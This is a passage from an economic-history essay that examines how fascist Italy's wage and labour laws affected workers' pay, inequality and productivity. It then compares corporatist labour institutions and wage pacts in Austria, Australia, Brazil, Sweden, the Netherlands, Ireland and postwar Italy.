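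*Italy's Industrial Great Depression* (2013) tests whether fascist wage and price policies help explain why industrial output and employment stayed below trend until at least 1936. Fascist policy in the 1930s aimed to keep workers' real wages constant, but it raised firms' labour costs relative to wholesale prices. The paper uses monthly data and a model that Bernanke and Carey published in 1996, in which firms produce less when wages are high relative to the prices they receive.

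Workers could do badly in the depression without their employers doing well. A worker on short time took home less, even if hourly pay kept up with the cost of living. For employers, wholesale prices could fall every month, while wage cuts came in occasional rounds.

### How much of the national income went to workers

Labour's share is the part of national income that pays for work, as opposed to profits, rent and interest. It is hard to calculate for Italy because so many people worked for themselves, and their income combined pay for their labour with a return on their land or shop. Gabbuti credited each of them with the average wage in their sector and counted the rest as income from capital.

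*Labor shares and inequality* (Gabbuti, 2021) traces labour's share of income in Italy from 1895 to 1970. The share was low until 1945, then caught up with the European average by the end of the 1950s. *A Noi! Income Inequality and Italian Fascism* (Gabbuti, 2020) describes the fascist years more closely. Labour's share collapsed during the First World War, recovered by 1922, and then declined to its lowest level on record in the early 1940s.

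Capital's share rose by almost ten percentage points between the March on Rome and 1929. It fell during the depression, when profits dropped faster than wages, which fits the squeeze on firms described above. It rose again from 1933 to a peak in 1942.

Company accounts show a similar recovery. Gabbuti cites figures for 21 large industrial companies whose operating profits rose from 7.1 per cent of capital in 1931 to 9.7 per cent in 1939. Large firms did better than small ones even in the worst years.

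### Inequality among workers and at the top

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 100 when one person has everything. Gómez-León and Gabbuti calculated it for every year from 1901 to 1950. They took the number of people in each occupation from the censuses, separated men from women and owners from employees, and gave each group an average income for the year. They then compared every pair of groups:

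Gini = 100 × (sum of income gap × first group's share of people × second group's share, over all pairs) ÷ average income

If nine workers earn 100 lire each and one owner earns 1,100, the average income is 200 lire and the gap between the owner and each worker is 1,000. The Gini is then 100 × (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 200, or 45. If the owner's income rises to 1,350 lire and the workers' incomes stay the same, the Gini rises to 50.

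Gómez-León and Gabbuti assume that everyone in a group earns the same, so their method misses inequality within groups. Their figures for owners' incomes are also uncertain because they had no reliable direct data. They instead assigned owners part of the national income left after subtracting everyone else's. They call these estimates tentative, but found the same trends under other assumptions.

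In 1922 the Gini coefficient was just below 40, its lowest level up to then. It had returned to its pre-war level by 1925 and reached a new peak in the 1930s. It was highest in 1944, at 54.6, when the corporative parliament was gone and war and inflation were wrecking the economy. By 1949 it had fallen to 35.5.

Most of the rise in inequality under fascism came from the gap between owners and everyone else, but pay also became more unequal among employees. Among people who worked for a living, the Gini coefficient rose by 15 points between 1922 and 1930. The gap between white-collar pay and manual wages widened. From 1925 to 1933 the gap between men's and women's pay widened back to its pre-war size, which did not happen in Britain or Germany. Men ran the fascist unions, which put men's jobs first. The unions therefore had some influence over how losses were divided among workers, even where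 they could do little about the total.

Gabbuti used records of a surtax on total personal income to estimate the income shares of the richest people in Italy. He found tables for seven years between 1925 and 1943 and compared them with estimates of the adult population and of all household income. The shares of the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent both peaked in 1936, although the depression had reduced top shares in most other countries.

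The income needed to enter the richest thousandth of adults shows the same recovery:

| Year | Income needed (lire at 1938 prices) | National income per person (lire at 1938 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 51,963 | 3,764 |
| 1930 | 40,909 | 3,435 |
| 1936 | 53,421 | 3,365 |

By 1936 the threshold had passed its 1925 level, while average income was still about 11 per cent lower.

Tax evasion makes these records an unreliable measure of the level of top incomes. The government had made it almost impossible to link stocks and bonds to their owners, and its finance minister admitted in 1925 that people evaded between half and three-quarters of the main income tax. But evasion can explain a rising top share only if the rich began to evade less, and Gabbuti finds no sign that they did. After 1936 the recorded top shares fell while profits kept growing, so the later figures probably miss more income.

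### Productivity after 1926

A smaller share of income might still have left workers better off in the long run if industry had become much more productive. *A tale of two Fascisms* (Giordano and Giugliano, 2015) tests this with a new dataset on labour productivity (output for a given amount of labour) in each branch of industry from 1911 to 1951.

Productivity grew quickly in the early fascist years, when the finance minister, Alberto De Stefani, was selling state businesses and removing wartime controls. It rose by 4.3 per cent a year in the more technically advanced industries. Growth slowed markedly after the government began intervening in the economy in about 1926–27, and productivity fell in the 1930s.

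The government wanted to move resources from old industries such as textiles into modern ones such as chemicals and engineering. In theory, this raises average productivity even if no single industry improves, because more people work where output per worker is high. Giordano and Giugliano separated this effect from improvement within each industry and found that the shift between industries contributed almost nothing to productivity growth.

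Researchers have linked the productivity slowdown to weaker competition. Where a few large firms came to control more of an industry, productivity tended to be lower and to grow more slowly. Firms protected from rivals have less reason to improve their methods, as critics of the permit law had warned. But low productivity could also have led to concentration, if firms in struggling industries were the most eager to merge or form cartels.

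Permits and compulsory cartels cannot have started the slowdown, because the laws that created them came in 1932 and 1933, some six years after it began, though they may have made the 1930s worse. One possible cause of the slowdown is the strong lira, which hurt exporters and pushed smaller firms into mergers before any permit law existed.

Even if the gains that employers reported in the Bedaux results of 1930 were real, they were not enough to prevent the industry-wide slowdown shown in these national figures.

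*Industrial policy and productivity growth in Fascist Italy*, a 2011 Oxford thesis, uses a broader measure, total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined labour, capital and land used to produce it. In Italy it stopped growing between the wars, a worse result than in Britain or Germany. Before 1914 it had grown faster in Italy than in Britain, so Italy's relative backwardness does not fully explain the change.

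Salamone (2025), in *Chasing the perfida Albione*, finds that by the late 1930s manufacturing was far more productive in Britain than in Italy, though Italy was relatively competitive in textiles and, to a lesser extent, in iron, steel and chemicals. Britain had industrialised long before Italy, so the gap alone is not evidence against fascist policy.

The regime's defenders can point to spending on machinery and transport equipment, which rose until 1931 and then held steady until 1940 despite the depression. In 1929 the value of industrial output overtook that of agriculture. Some historians think that protected profits paid for plants that proved useful after the war. But Giordano and Giugliano's results suggest that Italy got little extra productivity from this investment at the time.

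### What holidays and sick pay were worth

Workers gained some benefits that wages do not include. Contracts gave many of them paid holidays, sick pay and compensation for dismissal, and the state added family allowances and more social insurance.

The 1935 contract for assistants in cotton mills gives an idea of the size of these benefits. Assuming about 300 working days a year:

- Six days' paid holiday was worth 2 per cent of a year's pay, rising to about 3 per cent after five years.
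- Dismissal pay of eight days for each year of service was worth another 2.7 per cent, but only to someone who lost his job.
- A worker who was ill for a month received two-thirds of his pay, or about 5.6 per cent of a year's earnings.

These were real gains, particularly for people who fell ill or lost their jobs in the depression. But the holidays and dismissal pay together came to less than 5 per cent of pay, far less than a worker lost through the shorter week. Cotton assistants supervised other workers, so their terms may have been better than most. Workers also gained nothing from contract benefits that their employers failed to provide.

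Public welfare did little to move income from rich to poor. Contributions from workers and employers paid for most of it, and Gómez-León and Gabbuti cite a comparative study that places Italy among the least redistributive countries. The welfare system grew mainly in the late 1930s and favoured white-collar staff over manual workers. Gómez-León and Gabbuti's inequality figures leave out transfers such as family allowances, but including them would probably not change the overall picture much. Williamson sees the growth of state welfare as partly a response to the depression, so some of it might have happened under another government.

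### Other causes in the same years

Sylos Labini (2014), in *La politica economica del fascismo*, argues that any serious judgement of fascist policy must separate what was specific to Italy from what happened in every capitalist country. This is hard because so much changed at once:

| Date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Abolition of inheritance tax | Helped wealthy families |
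| 1925 | Higher tariffs on grain | Raised food prices |
| 1926–27 | Revaluation of the lira | Hurt exporters and pushed wages down |
| 1929 onwards | World depression | Cut output, prices and jobs |
| 1934 | Exchange controls and import licences | Protected firms from foreign competition |
| 1935–36 | War in Ethiopia and League of Nations sanctions | Raised military spending and the profits of favoured firms |

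Limits on emigration probably also held down unskilled workers' wages. Before 1914, emigration had made these workers scarcer and so raised their pay, but in the 1920s far fewer could leave. The Economic History Society's *Fascist Policy and the Great Depression in Italy* attributes the slow recovery partly to labour reforms and partly to credit, which industrial firms found hard to get after the state took over the biggest banks in 1933.

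Inequality had returned to its pre-war level by 1925, a year before the law on syndicates and nine years before the corporations, so neither can have caused that first increase. The destruction of the free unions and De Stefani's cuts and tax reforms came early enough to have caused it. The gap between men's and women's pay began to widen later, which better fits the period of fascist union control.

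Each study deals with the remaining causes differently. Giordano and Giugliano compare industries as well as years, which helps account for the depression because it hit all industries. But the strong lira hurt exporting industries most, so it could still distort the comparison. *Italy's Industrial Great Depression* relates output to wages and prices month by month, which captures sudden changes well. The currency also affects this result, because a weaker lira would have raised selling prices and made the same wages cheaper for firms. Gabbuti says his evidence on top incomes allows no causal interpretation.

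Gómez-León and Gabbuti compare Italy with Britain, Germany and Spain. Britain also held down wages in the 1920s to restore the value of its currency, and inequality rose there too. In the 1930s, British unions remained free, wages fell less than in Italy, and income was more evenly divided between workers and owners. Inequality rose in Germany under Hitler after 1933 and in Spain under Franco after 1939, and both regimes had destroyed independent unions.

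The comparison suggests that the depression alone did not raise inequality, and that control over labour was an important part of the cause. The three dictatorships also spent heavily on arms or war and favoured well-connected businesses, so the comparison cannot show how much labour control contributed. Gómez-León and Gabbuti say the question needs more formal testing.

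## Can the design be separated from the dictatorship?

Several democracies have used some of fascist Italy's labour laws. Their record is a more direct test of how much of the harm to Italian workers came from those laws and how much from the dictatorship, because wage and inequality figures cannot separate the two.

### Schmitter's two kinds of corporatism

In the early 1970s people still used "corporatism" mostly as another word for fascism. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), the American political scientist Philippe Schmitter wanted a definition that would fit Sweden as well as Portugal, so he left ideology out and described only how a country organises its interest groups and connects them to the government.

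Philippe Schmitter's definition of corporatism has nine parts. A country can arrive at each of them through interest groups' own efforts, which he called societal corporatism, or through government action, which he called state corporatism.

| Part of the definition | Societal corporatism | State corporatism |
|---|---|---|
| Few organisations | Existing groups agree to keep newcomers out | The government limits the number |
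| One for each category | Rivals merge or lose their members | The government abolishes rivals |
| Compulsory membership | Social pressure, dues deducted under a contract, or services people need | A legal duty to belong |
| No competition | Groups make agreements with one another | The state mediates, arbitrates and represses |
| Hierarchy | Organisations centralise as they grow | The government decrees it |
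| Division by function | Groups agree not to poach members | The government draws the boundaries |
| State recognition | Groups are strong enough to insist on it | Groups need it in order to exist |
| Monopoly of representation | Groups win it themselves | The government grants it |
| Limits on leaders and demands | Both sides agree on them | The government imposes them |

Schmitter put Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark in the societal group, and Fascist Italy in the state group with Portugal, Spain, Brazil and others. He treated both groups as ideal types that no country matches exactly.

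Italian workers' syndicates fit the right-hand column in almost every row. The employers' side fits it less well because Confindustria already existed and kept much of its leadership. Schmitter found the same imbalance in Brazil and Portugal, where governments suppressed existing workers' associations but tolerated or absorbed owners' associations.

Streeck (2005) writes in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* that under democratic corporatism, organised groups could govern themselves and share in making policy, provided they accepted that parliament came first.

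Schmitter's definition covers only representation, so it leaves out strike bans and labour courts. He also deliberately excluded joint bodies like the Italian corporations, because they were rare and did not work as units where they existed. Judging the whole Italian design therefore requires a longer list of features.

### The argument for separation

Someone who wanted to borrow from the Italian design could argue as follows:

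1. The Italian system was a bundle of distinct legal devices.
2. Several of these devices also exist in democracies.
3. Democracies have not needed to suppress anyone to use them.
4. The harm in Italy therefore came from the other devices.

The first premise is true as a matter of law, since parliaments have repealed one device and kept another. Australia dropped its general ban on strikes in 1930 but kept compulsory arbitration. Brazil ended compulsory union dues in 2017 but kept its single-union rule. But the devices still affect one another.

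For the second premise, the table takes the seven main devices in turn.

| Device | Democratic counterpart | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Single representation | Brazil: one union for each trade and area | Unions varied from effective to useless, and few leaders faced a rival |
| Compulsory dues | Austria: a levy for the Chamber of Labour | It pays for advice, research and legal help; opponents have tried to cut it |
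| Binding extension | Netherlands, from 1937 | It built on agreements between independent unions and employers |
| Strike ban | Australia, 1904–1930 | Strikes continued, and Parliament repealed the general ban |
| Compulsory arbitration | Australia, from 1904 | Unions grew, and the court set a minimum wage based on need |
| Appointed leaders | None of these countries as a democracy | Austrian members elect their chamber's assembly |
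| Joint economic powers | Netherlands: investment licensing from 1938, industry boards from 1950 | They grew piecemeal alongside free unions and an elected parliament |

Six of the seven have a counterpart, so the second premise holds. The exception is appointed leaders, through whom the Italian government controlled the workers' side.

The Dutch entries come from Schmitter's account. In 1935 the government began to extend cartel decisions to firms outside the cartel, and in 1937 it did the same for labour agreements. Boards that licensed investment followed in 1938 and were the nearest democratic equivalent of Italy's factory permits. In 1950 the Netherlands added boards for particular products and industries, with a Social and Economic Council above them. Schmitter saw this as a series of practical steps rather than a grand plan.

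He did not examine whether established Dutch firms used the licences to keep out competitors. Elected governments in India licensed new factories from the early 1950s, and official inquiries in the 1960s found that large business groups had obtained licences and left them unused to block rivals. Italian firms had done the same thing in the 1930s. Established firms can therefore use investment permits to block competitors under an elected government as well as under a dictatorship.

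### Austria: compulsory members, elected leaders

Austrian law makes most employees members of a Chamber of Labour, which represents them alongside the trade unions. Eurofound's *Chambers of Labour under renewed discussion* (2000) put the membership at about 2.8 million. Senior managers, some professions and parts of the public sector were exempt. Members paid up to 0.5 per cent of gross pay, with a ceiling, and this levy covered about nine-tenths of the chambers' spending.

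In these respects the chamber resembles an Italian syndicate, but its members choose who runs it. They vote in secret, direct elections every five years, and foreign workers can vote too, according to AK Wien's *The Chamber of Labour*, a leaflet from the Vienna chamber. Lists with ties to political parties compete openly. In 2024 the Social Democratic list won 57 per cent of the vote nationally, the conservatives 17 per cent and the Freedom Party's list 12 per cent, according to Kontrast (2024), a news site close to the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats came first in seven of the nine states and lost in the other two.

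Participation is modest. National turnout was 39.8 per cent in 2019, when 1.1 million people voted (AK Wien, 2023). *AK Wahl Wien 2024* (Hofinger and Laumer, 2024) reports the chamber's own projection of about 40 per cent for Vienna in 2024. Turnout in the employers' chamber, which is also compulsory, fell from 33.7 per cent in 2020 to 26.5 per cent in 2025 (WKÖ, 2025). Most members of both chambers pay for an organisation whose leaders they do not help to choose. But they are free to vote, whereas Italians outside the syndicate owed dues and had no vote.

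Austria also divides the work between two organisations. The chamber advises workers, studies draft laws and takes cases to court. The Trade Union Federation, which people join voluntarily, negotiates wages and can call strikes. Austrian workers therefore never have to join the body that bargains for them, and if the chamber became timid or fell under government control, the unions could still bargain without it. Italy put both jobs in one syndicate. The Austrian case is good evidence for compulsory membership and dues, but provides little evidence about combining them with a monopoly of wage bargaining.

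The chamber has also existed under more than one regime. The historian Florian Wenninger writes in an essay for Arsenal Berlin, a film institute, that the labour movement wanted the chamber because Social Democrats expected little help from conservative civil servants and professors, and so needed experts of their own. It opened in 1920 as an independent institution. After the coup of 1933–34, the Austrofascist government turned it into an office of the single state union. The new regime denied that workers and employers had conflicting interests, and the chamber gradually moved into welfare and cultural work. The Nazis dismantled it in 1938, and it returned after 1945.

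The same chamber represented workers under democracy and largely stopped doing so under dictatorship. The change came when it lost its independence, which supports the argument that the design can be separated from the dictatorship.

Since 1992 the chamber has also had a legal duty to help members with employment cases. Wenninger cites a study comparing court cases from before and after this reform. White-collar staff brought most of the earlier cases, but by 2010 almost two-thirds of plaintiffs were blue-collar workers, and the sums in dispute were smaller. In fascist Italy, by contrast, hardly anyone who still had a job dared to sue.

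### Australia: a strike ban with independent unions

Australia's unions lost a series of large strikes in the 1890s, and many of their leaders came to prefer arbitration. The federal Conciliation and Arbitration Act of 1904 created a court for disputes that crossed state borders. Registered unions could bring an employer before the court even if he refused to talk to them. The act also banned strikes and lockouts in these disputes, with fines of up to £1,000.

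Formally, this looks much like the Italian law of 1926, but Australian unions chose their own leaders and had their own party in Parliament. Their membership also grew quickly, from well under a tenth of employees in 1901 to about half by the early 1920s.

The court also used a different standard. In the 1907 Harvester case, the court's president, Henry Bournes Higgins, asked what an unskilled labourer needed to support a family in reasonable comfort, and arrived at seven shillings a day. Two years later, in a dispute at the Broken Hill mines, he held that a company that could not pay a living wage should give up the business rather than pay less. The later Italian law set an upper limit on wages but no such minimum.

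Even an independent court may lower wages in a slump. In 1931, during the depression, Australia's court cut wages under its awards by 10 per cent because it thought the economy could not afford them. Still, the Australian unions had argued against the cut, while the Italian seamen's syndicate offered cuts that even the judges thought too large.

Australian governments also sometimes used force. In 1949 a Labor government froze the funds of striking coal miners' unions, jailed some of their officials and sent soldiers to work the mines. Twenty years later a judge jailed Clarrie O'Shea, the secretary of the Melbourne tramway workers' union, over unpaid strike fines. Hundreds of thousands of workers walked out, someone else paid the fines, and O'Shea was free within a week. The courts rarely used the strike penalties after that.

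The third premise therefore needs qualifying. Australia punished strikers, but it did not destroy its unions to make arbitration work. Unlike in Italy, the unions survived the punishments and could make it politically impossible to repeat them.

### Brazil: the Italian model without the dictator

Brazil comes closest to testing whether the design can be separated from the dictatorship. Getúlio Vargas ruled it as a dictator from 1937 to 1945, and his 1937 constitution copied the article on recognised syndicates from the Italian Charter of Labour almost word for word. The labour code followed in 1943. Each trade in each area had one union, and every worker it represented paid it a day's wages a year, the same as the Italian maximum. The Ministry of Labour could remove union leaders.

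Both the elected governments after 1945 and the military dictatorship of 1964–85 kept the code. The democratic constitution of 1988 banned the state from interfering in unions but left the single unions and the compulsory payment in place. For almost thirty years, Brazil had two of the main features of the Italian system without government control of union leaders.

*What Do (Thousands Of) Unions Do?* (Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these unions did for workers' pay. Brazil has more than 6,000 unions, and a new workplace's union depends on its main activity and location. The study followed workers who changed jobs between 2009 and 2017. Moves between firms with the same union show how much pay differs between the firms. When a worker changes both firm and union, the researchers can subtract the part due to the firms and attribute the rest to the unions. If a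 move raises pay by 8 per cent, for example, and the new firm generally pays 5 per cent more than the old one, the change of union accounts for about 3 per cent.

They used 9.6 million moves of the second kind to estimate separate effects for 4,805 unions. On average, a union raised pay by about 1.8 per cent. This is similar to estimates for France (2 per cent), Germany (2 to 4 per cent) and Portugal (1 per cent), where collective agreements also cover many workers. The comparison is rough because the Brazilian baseline is unions with very little money, not workplaces without a union. But it gives no sign that Brazil's unions were unusually poor negotiators on average.

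The effect on pay varied widely around the average. The best quarter of unions raised pay by 10.7 per cent, about as much as unions in the United States, while some unions seem to have lowered it. To explain the negative results, Derenoncourt and colleagues suggest that some unions may have traded wages for other benefits, and that others may have served their own leaders, who had a guaranteed income and little competition.

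The election records make the second explanation plausible. Almost every union election had only one slate of candidates, and in a typical union the winners took between 89 and 99 per cent of the vote. Those results resemble the uncontested meetings that Field read about in *Il Lavoro Fascista*, although no Brazilian ministry had to approve the winners.

Unions tended to get higher pay if they:

- had gone on strike, which only 22 per cent did in these years
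- signed many agreements with individual firms
- were local and represented fewer workers
- held a general assembly before choosing leaders
- had some competition in their elections

These are correlations, and a union with confident members may both strike more and win more without one causing the other. But they fit the Italian evidence, which suggests that leaders bargain harder when members can replace them and when the union can back up a refusal.

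In November 2017 a Brazilian labour reform made the annual payment to unions voluntary. The payment had been the unions' main income and brought in 3.6 billion reals that year, according to Neeser and Camargo in *Brazil Unions Struggle After Labor Reform*. The Brazilian Report (2022) found from Labour Ministry data that union revenue fell by 97.5 per cent between 2017 and 2021. Agreements covered workers whether or not they paid, so even a satisfied worker could save the money, and the fall in revenue does not prove that workers thought their unions worthless.

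The change in wages is more informative. Derenoncourt and colleagues compared labour markets where unions had been effective with those where they had not. After the reform, wages in the first group fell by 3.8 per cent relative to the second. The drop came about a year after the reform, once most of the old agreements had expired. The reform also loosened the rules on outsourcing, which could explain part of the drop. But the timing suggests that compulsory dues had been funding something useful in the more effective unions. Fourteen union leaders in Belo Horizonte told Brasileiro and Brasileiro (2021) the same, though they had an obvious interest in defending the dues.

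Workers could also tell good unions from bad ones to some extent. Among unions that treated more and less educated workers about equally, those with high pay gains were 8.3 percentage points more likely to keep receiving contributions than those with low gains.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three, because a device that is harmless in one setting can do damage in another. Compulsory dues let an elected leader hire lawyers and survive a long dispute, but an appointed leader with the same income can ignore the people who pay him. A strike ban likewise harms workers more when the officials who decide whether to go to court owe their jobs to the ministry.

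In Brazil, single representation and compulsory dues left many union leaders with little reason to answer to members, even after the state had stopped choosing them. Some of the harm therefore came from devices that democracies adopted. Inequality was also already rising before Italy's law of 1926, so some of the harm predates all of these devices.

A democracy can probably use most of these devices, but workers would gain from them only if they could replace their leaders and reject a bad agreement.

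### Does corporatism restrain workers under any government?

The Canadian political scientist Leo Panitch thought even this was too generous. In his view, corporatism in democracies draws union leaders into national bodies where they accept smaller pay rises for the good of the economy. They have to hold their members to the deal, while employers go on deciding where to invest. Elections and free unions change how governments get wage restraint, he thought, but wage restraint is still the purpose.

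Some of the evidence supports him. The Australian court cut wages in 1931. Ost describes tripartite boards in post-communist Europe where governments regularly ignored unions' suggestions and gave them "proposals" that often turned out not to be negotiable. He calls this "illusory corporatism". The countries had elections, but their unions were too weak to make anyone bargain.

According to van der Walt's *Against Corporatism*, however, Panitch regarded pacts that exchange wage restraint for jobs and welfare as typical of corporatism but not inevitable. Marks (1986) also quotes him on the "manifest instability" of such arrangements in liberal democracies by the late 1960s and early 1970s.

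That instability counts against the claim that the regime makes little difference. Democratic arrangements broke down because workers could strike against them, vote out the leaders who had signed them or leave the union. Italian workers under fascism had none of these options, and their system lasted until the regime fell. Panitch's argument is a good reason to distrust a body in which workers promise restraint and employers promise nothing enforceable, but a weaker reason to reject every body in which labour, capital and the state share decisions.

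### Would a hostile government take them over?

Another objection is that these devices are safe only while the government is friendly. A compulsory organisation with a full list of members and a steady income is convenient for anyone who wants to control labour.

Austria and Brazil both show the danger that a dictatorship will use the labour institutions and laws it inherits. In 1934 the Austrofascists converted the existing chamber instead of building a new body. In Brazil, the power to remove union leaders stayed in the labour code through nearly two decades of elected government, and after the 1964 coup the military used it against hundreds of unions.

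Voluntary unions were no safer from dictatorship. Italy's free unions had no compulsory membership or state funding, and the fascists destroyed them anyway. Austria's dictatorship did the same to its free unions in 1934. A dictatorship can defeat either kind of union, so compulsory membership and state funding mainly affect how much effort that takes.

They matter more under elected governments, which seldom ban unions but can easily change a levy. In 2000 Austria's Freedom Party, newly in government, wanted to lower the chamber's maximum levy from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of pay. Eurofound calculated that this would have cut the chamber's budget by 40 per cent. UnserTirol24's *FPÖ Tirol stellt Pflichtmitgliedschaft in Wirtschaftskammer infrage* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the party's leader in Tyrol used a dispute over the employers' chamber to question compulsory membership altogether.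 Brazil's reform went much further and removed most union income with a single law.

Two safeguards would offer some protection, though neither would stop a determined dictator. The first is to leave out the state's power to dismiss union leaders. This is the most dangerous item in the Brazilian code, and a democracy does not need it. The second is to keep wage bargaining in a voluntary union separate from the statutory body, as Austria does for workers, so that a government cannot silence both by changing one law.

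### Does it matter that Italy's free unions were crushed first?

The hardest part of the Italian case to set aside is that repression came before exclusive representation. The free metalworkers' union had easily beaten the fascists in Turin's factory elections, so an honest rule licensing the most popular union would have shut them out there. Exclusive representation worked for the regime only because squads, police and the test of "national faith" had removed the competition.

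In Australia and Austria, by contrast, workers had built unions that had fought employers for decades before the law created the new institutions. The unions wanted these institutions, which added to the organisation workers already had.

Schmitter thought societal corporatism all but required a past in which groups had organised independently, fought one another and gained some mutual respect. He argued that a country with state corporatism could not reach it simply by relaxing its controls, because its official organisations had weak loyalties and little practice in representing anyone. He expected such a country to go through a period of open, competitive interest politics first.

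Brazil's experience only partly supports his view. The country became a democracy without first abolishing the old unions. Removing the ministry's control allowed some of them to learn to bargain well, but good unions did not become common. A generation later, many others still had only one slate of candidates in their elections and little effect on pay.

The objection therefore does not rule out using the devices where workers already have independent organisations, but it is much stronger where they have none. A government that licenses a union in an unorganised trade has to pick the first leaders or let someone else pick them, and the Brazilian record suggests that leaders who start with a monopoly and a guaranteed income may go unchallenged for a long time.

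## Tripartite bargaining under democratic governments

Free unions have sometimes settled for less than they could have won by striking, in voluntary agreements with employers, usually with the government as a third party or close at hand. Schmitter would have called this societal corporatism. Most of these agreements dealt with wages, and a few with new machines.

### Why a large union may ask for less

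The American economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*. A group can gain from a demand that makes the whole economy less productive, such as a rule that keeps out newcomers. Its members also bear part of the loss, and how much they bear depends on their share of national income.

Suppose a union's members receive 1 per cent of national income. A demand would bring them 10 million and cost the economy 500 million. They bear 5 million of the cost, so they still come out 5 million ahead. If the members received half of national income, they would bear 250 million of the cost and lose heavily. A demand pays only if:

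gain to members > members' share of national income × loss to the whole economy

The small union would accept a loss to the economy of up to a hundred times its own gain, and the large one would accept a loss of up to twice its gain. The large union, which Olson called an "encompassing" organisation, can still gain from some demands that harm the economy, but from far fewer than the small one can.

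The argument assumes that members stay in the organisation when it compromises on their behalf, but in Italy many did not. Locke and Baccaro (1995), in *Italian Industrial Relations*, describe how the three main union confederations in 1975 won a wage indexation system that gave everyone the same cash increase when prices rose. This helped the low-paid but eroded the pay of skilled workers. Teachers, train drivers and others formed their own grass-roots committees, and in 1987 up to 78 per cent of drivers joined strikes against a contract the confederations had signed.

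### The hump-shaped curve

Lars Calmfors and John Driffill applied similar reasoning to wages in 1988. They expected a union's restraint to depend on the level at which it bargained:

- **One firm:** if the firm raises prices to pay higher wages, it loses customers to its rivals. The union holds back to protect jobs.
- **One industry:** all the rivals raise prices together, so customers have few alternatives. People outside the industry bear most of the cost.
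- **The whole country:** every price rises, so workers pay for one another's wage increases. The union again has a reason to hold back.

If an industry's wages rise by 10 per cent and its prices by 6 per cent, and its workers spend 2 per cent of their income on its products, their cost of living rises by only 0.12 per cent. If wages and prices rise by the same amounts in every industry, their cost of living rises by about 6 per cent.

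Calmfors and Driffill therefore expected a hump-shaped curve, with unemployment low at both ends and highest in the middle, where unions bargained for one industry. These unions were "strong enough to cause major disruptions" but too narrow to bear much of the cost.

Later tests gave conflicting results. The economist Robert Rowthorn found the hump in data for the 1980s but not for the 1970s. David Soskice argued that the hump depended on how researchers classified Japan and Switzerland, where wage bargaining looked decentralised but employers coordinated it behind the scenes.

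*The role of collective bargaining systems for labour market performance*, a 2019 study for the OECD by Denk, Garnero and colleagues, concludes that later research gave the hump little support. The study compared 35 countries between 1980 and 2016 and found that coordination mattered more than the level of bargaining. In a coordinated system, different industries follow a common wage target, often one that exporters can afford. Countries with such systems had higher employment and lower unemployment than countries where each firm bargained alone.

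The finding may not be causal. The estimate for firm-level systems relies on changes in Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Ireland's national pay bargaining broke down in 2009, during a banking crisis that would have destroyed jobs anyway. However, Denk and colleagues got much the same result when they also used lasting differences between countries.

Pastore and Shorman (2018), in *Calmfors and Driffill Revisited*, find a hump in data for 1993 to 2014. But the usual measures of centralisation hardly changed over those years, so Pastore and Shorman relied mainly on union membership and on how many workers were covered by collective agreements. Their result may therefore reflect the reach of unions more than the level at which unions bargained.

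The middle of the curve is disputed, but Driffill wrote in 2006 that the prediction of wage restraint and low unemployment under highly centralised or coordinated bargaining had "survived scrutiny". However, Calmfors found in *Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance* that centralisation makes it harder for wages to change relative to one another. The OECD study also found slower productivity growth where centralised agreements covered many workers and left firms little room to adapt them.

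### Saltsjöbaden, 1938

Sweden had some of the worst industrial conflict in the world in the 1920s. In 1931 soldiers shot five people dead at Ådalen during a protest against strike-breakers. The government threatened to regulate disputes by law. To prevent this, the union confederation LO and the employers' confederation SAF signed their own agreement at Saltsjöbaden in December 1938.

Both sides promised to negotiate before any strike or lockout and not to target third parties. Employers accepted rules on notice and consultation before dismissals, but kept the right to direct the work, including the choice of machines. Strikes were rare for the next three decades. They had already been declining since the mid-1930s, after the Social Democrats came to power, so the pact was probably only part of the reason.

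The government did not sign, but it later made the arrangement easier for workers to accept. In 1951 two LO economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, proposed equal pay for equal work in every firm. Inefficient firms would have to modernise or close, and the state would pay to retrain and relocate the people who lost their jobs. LO could then support new technology even when it eliminated some members' current jobs. National wage bargaining lasted until 1983, when the engineering employers left to make their own agreement.

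### Wassenaar, 1982

By 1982 about a tenth of the Dutch workforce was unemployed, and the new government was threatening to set wages by law. In November, union and employer leaders reached an agreement at Wassenaar, near The Hague. The unions would give up automatic wage increases in line with prices, and employers would negotiate over shorter hours and jobs. Many industries then cut the working week from 40 hours to 38.

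Profits recovered and employment grew, though much of the growth was in part-time jobs. Unemployment was below 4 per cent by 2001. That figure overstates the success, because by 1990 almost 900,000 people were receiving disability benefits, and many of them would otherwise have counted as unemployed.

Dutch workers paid for much of the shorter week through lower wage growth, as Italian workers had paid for theirs in 1934 through lower weekly wages. But Dutch unions could refuse the terms industry by industry, and could strike if employers broke the agreement.

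### Ireland, 1987 to 2009

In 1987 Ireland had unemployment of about 17 per cent and a public debt larger than its yearly national income. That year, unions, employers, farmers and the government agreed the Programme for National Recovery, under which pay would rise by about 2.5 per cent a year for three years and the government would cut income tax. Six more national agreements followed.

Unemployment fell to about 4 per cent by 2000, and take-home pay rose. American investment, European Union funds and low corporation tax contributed to these gains, as well as the pacts. Profits grew faster than wages, which supports the objection that pacts hold pay down. Many foreign companies refused to recognise unions, although they benefited from the wage restraint that unions had agreed to.

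The system depended on the government having something to offer. When the property boom ended, tax revenue collapsed. In December 2009 the government broke off talks with the public-sector unions and cut their members' pay by law. Private employers withdrew from the national pay agreement soon afterwards.

### Italy, July 1993

Italian unions and employers had tried a similar exchange in 1983, but it lasted only a year. In 1984 the government limited wage indexation by decree, despite opposition from the Communist wing of CGIL, the largest union confederation. The confederations split, and national pacts stopped for the rest of the decade.

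Tripartite agreements returned during the currency crisis of 1992. In July of that year the union confederations accepted the end of wage indexation, a wage freeze for the rest of the year and a one-year ban on wage bargaining in individual firms. Locke and Baccaro point out that the text was mainly a statement of the government's economic policy, which it asked unions and employers to endorse. Protesters assaulted the leaders of two confederations at rallies. The pact is a fair example of a government using an agreement to share the blame for unpopular measures.

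The protocol of July 1993 gave workers more in return:

- Unions, employers and the government would meet each May and September to set guidelines for wages, in line with the government's economic forecasts.
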